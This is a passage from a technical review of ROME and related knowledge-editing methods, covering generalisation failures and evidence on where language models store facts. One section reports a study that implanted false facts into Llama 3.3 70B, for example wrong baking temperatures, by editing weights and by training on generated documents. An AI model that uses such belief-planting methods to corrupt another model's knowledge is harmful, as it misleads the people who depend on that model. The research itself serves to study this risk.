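In *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested ROME on Llama 3.1 8B with two kinds of prompts. On prompts about a different property of the edited subject, the edit's new object ranked above the correct answer 57.4% of the time, up from 2.2% before editing. On prompts about the same property of other subjects, the rate rose only from 10.4% to 15.5%. CounterFact tests only the second kind, so its specificity score misses most of this damage.

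### Can the model use the new fact?

ROME's edits work in only one direction, as Meng and colleagues acknowledge. "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits, whereas a person who learns one also knows the other. A prompt that starts with the city produces a different key, and the first edit hardly changes the layer's output for that key. CounterFact doesn't include reversed prompts.

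It also doesn't test whether a model can combine the new fact with others. He, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this with ROME on GPT-J in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*. One question was which country the world's tallest building is in. Answering it takes two facts, or "hops": the building is the Burj Khalifa, and the Burj Khalifa is in the United Arab Emirates. They edited the first fact in 240 cases, for instance making the Eiffel Tower the tallest building, so the answer should become France. In another 359 cases they edited the second, for instance moving the Burj Khalifa to Spain.

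With edits to layer 5, the model correctly answered 28.3% of the two-hop questions when the edit changed the first fact and 3.9% when it changed the second, an average of 16.1%. When asked about each fact separately after first-hop edits, it correctly answered 92.5% of reworded questions about the new fact and 90.8% of questions about the unedited one. If those errors were independent, it could recall both facts about 84% of the time.

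The order of the layers may explain this. Earlier research suggested that models identify the intermediate answer in early layers and use it to recall the second fact in later ones. A second fact written into layer 5 may therefore come too early, before the model has worked out which building the question is about. The results of editing layer 20 fit this explanation. Accuracy rose to 10.0% for second-hop edits and fell to 3.3% for first-hop edits.

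The new fact can also be too strong, so the model gives an intermediate answer, such as "Eiffel Tower", when the question asks for a country. After layer-5 edits, He and colleagues blocked the intermediate answer from the output, and the number of correct answers rose from 85 to 121.

Their remedy, Redundant Editing, writes the same fact into several layers. With six layers, average two-hop accuracy nearly doubled to 31.6%, but for first-hop edits it fell from 28.3% to 23.3%. On 100 CounterFact records, the neighborhood score also dropped from 76.3 to 17.0 and fluency from 620.9 to 289.8. With damage this severe, the method seems to have little practical use.

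The prompts in this study contained eight sample questions with short answers, to discourage the model from reasoning in steps. Ye and colleagues instead asked multi-hop questions as ordinary chat messages and let newer models answer freely. A language model graded how well the answers agreed with the inserted fact. After ROME edits, Llama 3.1 8B scored 55.0 out of 100 and Qwen3.5-9B scored 65.8, compared with 3.4 and 6.4 without editing. Most of Qwen's correct answers worked through the first fact and then the second.

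Writing down the intermediate answer probably helps because the model then processes it from the first layer again, so the position of the edit matters less. The two studies used different models and questions, so they don't show how much of the two-hop failure this explains. But ROME edits can clearly score higher than they did in the earlier tests, although 24.2% of the Qwen answers still received the lowest grade.

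### Context, negation and challenge

An edited model can fail even a simple question about the new fact after a longer conversation. Ma, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models*, tested ROME on Llama 2 7B with CounterFact edits. Accuracy was 99.9% on the edit prompt alone but fell to 55.7% when a passage about the subject came first, even though they had removed the original answer from the passage. When the user expressed doubt about the new fact, accuracy was 16.9%, and the model went back to the old answer in 40.7% of cases. Some of that last drop may reflect the model's general tendency to give in to users rather than a weakness of the edit.

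Tests with negation have concentrated on ROME's successors. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, made 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B with each of nine methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit but not ROME. After changing Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue to English, for example, they gave the model the prompt "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not", which it should not complete with "English". On CounterFact data, models edited with MEMIT produced the new object for 98.2% of the normal prompts and 69.4% of the negated ones. The figures for AlphaEdit were 95.6% and 73.1%.

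ROME could well behave the same way, since all these methods write at the subject's last token, before the model has read the word "not". However, *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* overstates its case when it describes a total collapse on all four datasets. On Wiki-Counterfact, one of the four, models edited with MEMIT gave the new object for only 6.2% of negated prompts, compared with 77.5% of normal ones. The main results also lack an unedited model for comparison, so they don't separate the effect of editing from a general difficulty with negation.

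A second test in the same study asked Qwen2.5 7B whether the edited statement was true or false. Models edited with MEMIT completed 93.4% of the CounterFact prompts with the new object but labeled only 37.3% of the matching statements true, so the edits often changed the completion without producing a consistent true-or-false answer.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested edits on tasks less like the original prompt. They inserted 24 false facts into Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, using AlphaEdit rather than ROME. For the false fact that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, they asked the model to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. They also had a second model argue against the false fact over four turns of conversation. AlphaEdit did poorly throughout, often changing one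 consequence of a fact but not the others. The test put AlphaEdit at somewhat of a disadvantage, because each fact came with a story of several paragraphs that had to be broken into a series of one-sentence edits.

Training the model on generated documents that treated the false fact as true worked much better. The model usually applied the resulting beliefs in related tasks and kept them through the debate, except for the least plausible ones, such as a different law of gravity. But this method used 40,000 documents for each fact, while ROME needs a single sentence.

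## Does a successful edit show where the fact was stored?

A successful edit shows that a layer can hold a new fact, but not that it held the old one. In 2022, Meng and colleagues drew the stronger conclusion that GPT models store their facts in the middle MLP layers, at the subject's last token. Their evidence was that causal tracing pointed to this location and ROME's edits worked best there.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" hypothesizes that several middle MLP layers each return properties of the subject, and that their outputs add up in the residual stream. Attention in later layers would then copy the sum to the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the answer.

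An edit directly tests only whether a layer can be written to, not whether that layer helps recall the old fact or is the only one that holds it. Causal tracing provides evidence about recall, but neither method rules out that other layers also hold the fact.

### What causal tracing measures

For each fact, Meng and colleagues ran the model on the same prompt in three ways:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally, and the researchers save all its internal vectors.
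2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors that first represent the subject's tokens, so the model loses much of its information about the subject.
3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but put one saved vector back at a chosen token and layer. The later layers then run as usual.

The indirect effect of that vector is the probability of the right answer in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run.

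They did this for 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL knew. The noise reduced the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring the residual vector at layer 15 of the subject's last token recovered 8.7 percentage points, almost half of the loss. Restoring late layers at the prompt's last token also had a strong effect, which is unsurprising because the model computes its answer from that position.

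A residual vector contains everything the earlier layers have added, so this result doesn't show which weights the information came from. Meng and colleagues therefore restored MLP and attention outputs separately. At the subject's last token, the effect peaked at 6.6 points for MLP outputs and was 1.6 points for attention outputs.

Both figures come from restoring ten neighboring layers at once, because restoring a single layer's output did almost nothing. The tracing results point to a stretch of about ten layers out of 48, which counts against the idea that one layer holds a fact. Meng and colleagues inferred that the information builds up across layers.

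They also restored a residual vector while freezing the later MLP outputs at that token in their corrupted state. Restoring vectors from the lowest layers then no longer helped recover the answer, while restoring vectors from higher layers mostly still did. Freezing attention did not cause a similar loss. This is good evidence that the middle MLP layers take part in recall, since the early vectors identify the subject but need those layers to produce the answer.

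Some individual cases differ from the average. When the model located the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, the decisive token was in "Mitsubishi", not "Electric". When it predicted where Madame de Montesson died, the decisive token was "Madame", so the model may have been guessing from a French title instead of recalling a fact about her.

### Where edits work best

To test the hypothesis, Meng and colleagues applied ROME at different layers and tokens of GPT-2 XL. Edits worked best at the subject's last token, and generalization peaked at layer 18, next to layer 17, where the MLP tracing effect was centered. Edits at earlier or later tokens generalized poorly, affected other subjects, or both.

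Meng and colleagues also fine-tuned the attention weights in layer 33, where attention had its strongest tracing effect, so that the model would place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model completed the edit prompt with "Rome", but when asked what the Eiffel Tower was, it still described the tower as a symbol of France. After a ROME edit, it described the tower as the symbol of Rome. They concluded that the MLP edit had changed the recalled fact, while the attention edit had only changed which word followed a particular prompt.

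However, the two edits differed in method as well as location. The attention edit used constrained fine-tuning, which had also generalized poorly when applied to an MLP layer in the CounterFact tests. The attention edit may therefore have failed because of the method rather than the location.

### Comparing the two fact by fact

The match between tracing and editing was a match between averages, which doesn't show that the two agree for any particular fact. Suppose a model has three layers and knows two facts:

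| | Early layer | Middle layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing effect, fact A | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Tracing effect, fact B | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Average tracing effect | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| Edit success, both facts | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The average tracing effect and average edit success both peak in the middle layer, although neither fact has its strongest tracing effect there. In the early layer, the two facts have very different tracing effects, but edits to them succeed equally often.

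Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared tracing and editing results for each of 652 facts that GPT-J knew. They measured how much of the lost probability tracing restored at a layer, and how much a ROME edit at the same layer raised the probability of the new object. If an edit works by replacing the stored fact, it should work better at layers where tracing restores more of the probability.

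The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers. Many facts had their strongest tracing effects outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT usually edit, such as layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, yet edits to those facts still worked.

Hase and colleagues then asked what predicts edit success across layers. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation (R² = 0.947). Tracing alone accounted for 1.6%, and adding it to the choice of layer raised the total only to 94.8%.

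High edit scores may partly explain these R² values. The average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so most of the variation is probably between the last layer and the others. This makes the choice of layer look very informative and leaves little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with paraphrase and neighborhood scores, with GPT-2 XL, and with another set of facts, so the high scores are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

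They also tried tasks in which a fact's location might matter more, such as erasing the fact or strengthening it. Across all tasks and four editing methods, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation. The link was clearest in a rather artificial task that resembles tracing, in which the edit makes the model give the right answer despite noise in the subject.

### How an edit can work in the wrong layer

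Meng and colleagues had allowed for part of this result. They conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store any fact equally well, in which case edits should work in many middle layers, including ones that don't hold the original fact. But then an edit at layer 18 should succeed wherever the original fact is stored, so its success is weaker evidence that the fact is stored there. The conjecture also doesn't explain why edits to layers 1 and 25 of GPT-J's 28 layers, which are outside the middle, scored above 96% on the edit prompt.

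Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit can override information from other layers. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Suppose, for example, that three layers each add 2 to the score for "Seattle", and that an edit makes a fourth layer add 10 to the score for "Paris". The answer changes to "Paris", although the first three layers still hold the old fact. ROME is well suited to overriding other layers because it searches for whatever value makes the model produce the new object.

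The override explanation remains a hypothesis. Hase and colleagues point out that the explanation would be surprising if true, because later layers depend on the right input from earlier ones and swapping layers arbitrarily greatly damages a model. Meng and colleagues, however, based their conjecture on a study of BERT in which reordering layers had little effect.

Hase and colleagues do accept that tracing helped to identify the role of the subject's last token, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. They don't reject tracing as a way to find where a model's internal vectors carry information, but they argue that this is a different question from where an edit will work best.

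### Writing where nothing was stored

A more direct test is to write an association into a place that had almost no role before. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, did this in a model he had trained with the same architecture as GPT-2 small. He picked pairs of common tokens at random and tried to make the model predict the second after the first. For each edit, he chose one hidden neuron that was barely active on ordinary text. Without gradient descent, he set its input weights to detect the first token and its output weights to promote the second.

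The weakest edit that worked raised the second token from rank 578 to rank 1 where the first token appeared. Elsewhere, the second token's rank hardly changed, from 778 to 782. The model's loss on new text, a measure of its prediction error, rose from 3.173 to 3.181. The pair was random and the neuron nearly unused, so the edit's success can't be a sign that the neuron already stored the association.

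This task is simpler than ROME's because it links one token to another, with no named subject, relation or rewordings. The model is also small. Across the strengths and layers he tested, only 32% of the neuron edits and 10% of the attention edits put the target in the top ten without promoting it elsewhere or raising the loss by 10% or more. Attention can therefore hold a new association too, but it is harder to write one there.

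ROME also works in a model with no separate MLP layers. Mamba is a language model that carries information forward in a running state instead of using attention. Each of its blocks has two paths, one that brings in information from earlier tokens and a gate that controls the flow. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) traced 400 facts in the 2.8-billion-parameter version. They replaced the subject with another, such as Michael Jordan with Pelé, instead of adding noise. They found strong effects, as in GPT models, in early-to-middle layers at the subject's last token and in later layers at the prompt's last token.

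They then applied ROME to three matrices: the input to the path that carries earlier information, the input to the gate, and the output of the whole block. Edits to any of the three worked well across a range of early and middle layers, but it is unlikely that each matrix was the only place the fact was stored. The location still mattered. Editing the output matrix gave the best results, and edits to the gate suddenly became less effective at some middle layers, even though its tracing pattern was the most similar to that of an MLP layer.

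Sen Sharma and colleagues speculate that recall concentrates at the subject's last token because the model processes text from left to right. At that token, the model first has the whole name and can retrieve information about the subject before processing the text that follows.

Masked diffusion models provide a test of this idea. They start with an answer of blanks and fill it in over several steps, and every token can draw on the text on both sides. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, traced facts in two such models, LLaDA and Dream. The main early effect was again in the early-to-middle MLP layers at the subject's last token, though it was weaker and more spread out than in comparable left-to-right models.

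Dream could have inherited the pattern, because its developers started from the weights of a left-to-right model. But LLaDA's developers trained their model from scratch, so left-to-right reading can't be necessary for the pattern, although it may strengthen it.

Park and Jo edited these models with MEMIT. The edits worked best at the subject's last token, fairly well at its first, and much less well at later tokens. They succeeded across many layers, but the best range only partly matched the tracing results, so Park and Jo chose the layers by testing edits directly.

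They also found that an edit can fail at a location where a differently optimized edit would work. One-token answers were about as easy to edit as in left-to-right models, but results got much worse as answers became longer. MEMIT had optimized its value with the whole answer blank, whereas during generation the model also processes partly completed answers. Including these in the optimization largely restored performance at the same location. Whether an edit succeeds or fails is therefore only weak evidence of where the fact is stored.

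### Can a few neurons hold a fact?

In 2022, Damai Dai and colleagues proposed a narrower location for facts. Under their knowledge-neuron thesis, a fact can be traced to two to five MLP neurons. They looked for neurons whose activation strongly affected the probability of the right answer, then changed those neurons to alter the answer.

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, applied the same search to grammar. They used 1,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "Carl cures those horses" and "Carl cures that horses". In BERT, a model that fills in blanks, they found one neuron for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those". By their measures, grammar was about as localized as facts, and in the same upper layers.

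Switching off the plural neuron made plural words less likely, including words the search hadn't used, such as "both" and "several". It also made "scattered" less likely, although that word can go with singular nouns, so the neuron seems to respond partly to which words often occur together, not only to a rule of grammar. The neurons influenced the model's choice between the two words but didn't control it, since these edits reversed the choice in at most 5.2% of cases.

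Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP layers store patterns of word use and not knowledge. Their evidence that the layers store such patterns is stronger than their evidence that the layers don't store knowledge. Finding a neuron for grammar doesn't show that other neurons hold no facts, and whether a pattern linking "Space Needle" to "Seattle" counts as knowledge is partly a matter of definition. The small effect of the neuron edits is a more serious problem for the knowledge neuron thesis, though less so for ROME, which spreads each change over all the neurons in a layer.

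They make two criticisms of ROME. First, they didn't find separate early and late sites when they traced grammatical patterns or many individual facts. Second, ROME's edits didn't carry over to synonyms. After an edit made GPT-2 XL recommend a lawyer for a toothache, the model still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". This suggests the edit changed something tied to a particular wording of the subject, but it doesn't show where the model had stored the original association.

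In *Knowledge Localization*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024) tried to revise the thesis. They asked about each fact in several ways and checked whether the search found the same neurons each time. In Llama 3 8B, 77% of the facts fell below their threshold for consistency in all three versions of the search. Even among the facts above it, on average fewer than 20% of the neurons appeared for more than one wording.

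Erasing neurons gave a similar result. For the inconsistent facts in Llama 3 8B, removing the neurons found for one question scored 0.34 out of 1 on that question but only 0.04 on rewordings. Removing the neurons found for all the wordings raised the score on rewordings to 0.40 but also more than doubled the model's perplexity. One would expect this if each wording relies on partly different neurons.

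Chen and colleagues propose that neurons correspond to questions instead of facts, and that attention selects which neurons to use. When they weakened the strongest attention scores, the neurons for the current question became less active, while other neurons changed little. This result fits their proposal, but it would also happen if attention only carried the information those neurons respond to.

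Their findings don't directly contradict ROME's account of recall. The activations at the subject's last token don't depend on later words, so rewording those words can only change how much the answer relies on these activations and which neurons matter at later tokens. The MLP layers could therefore supply the same information about the Space Needle every time, while different neurons at later tokens help turn it into an answer to each question.
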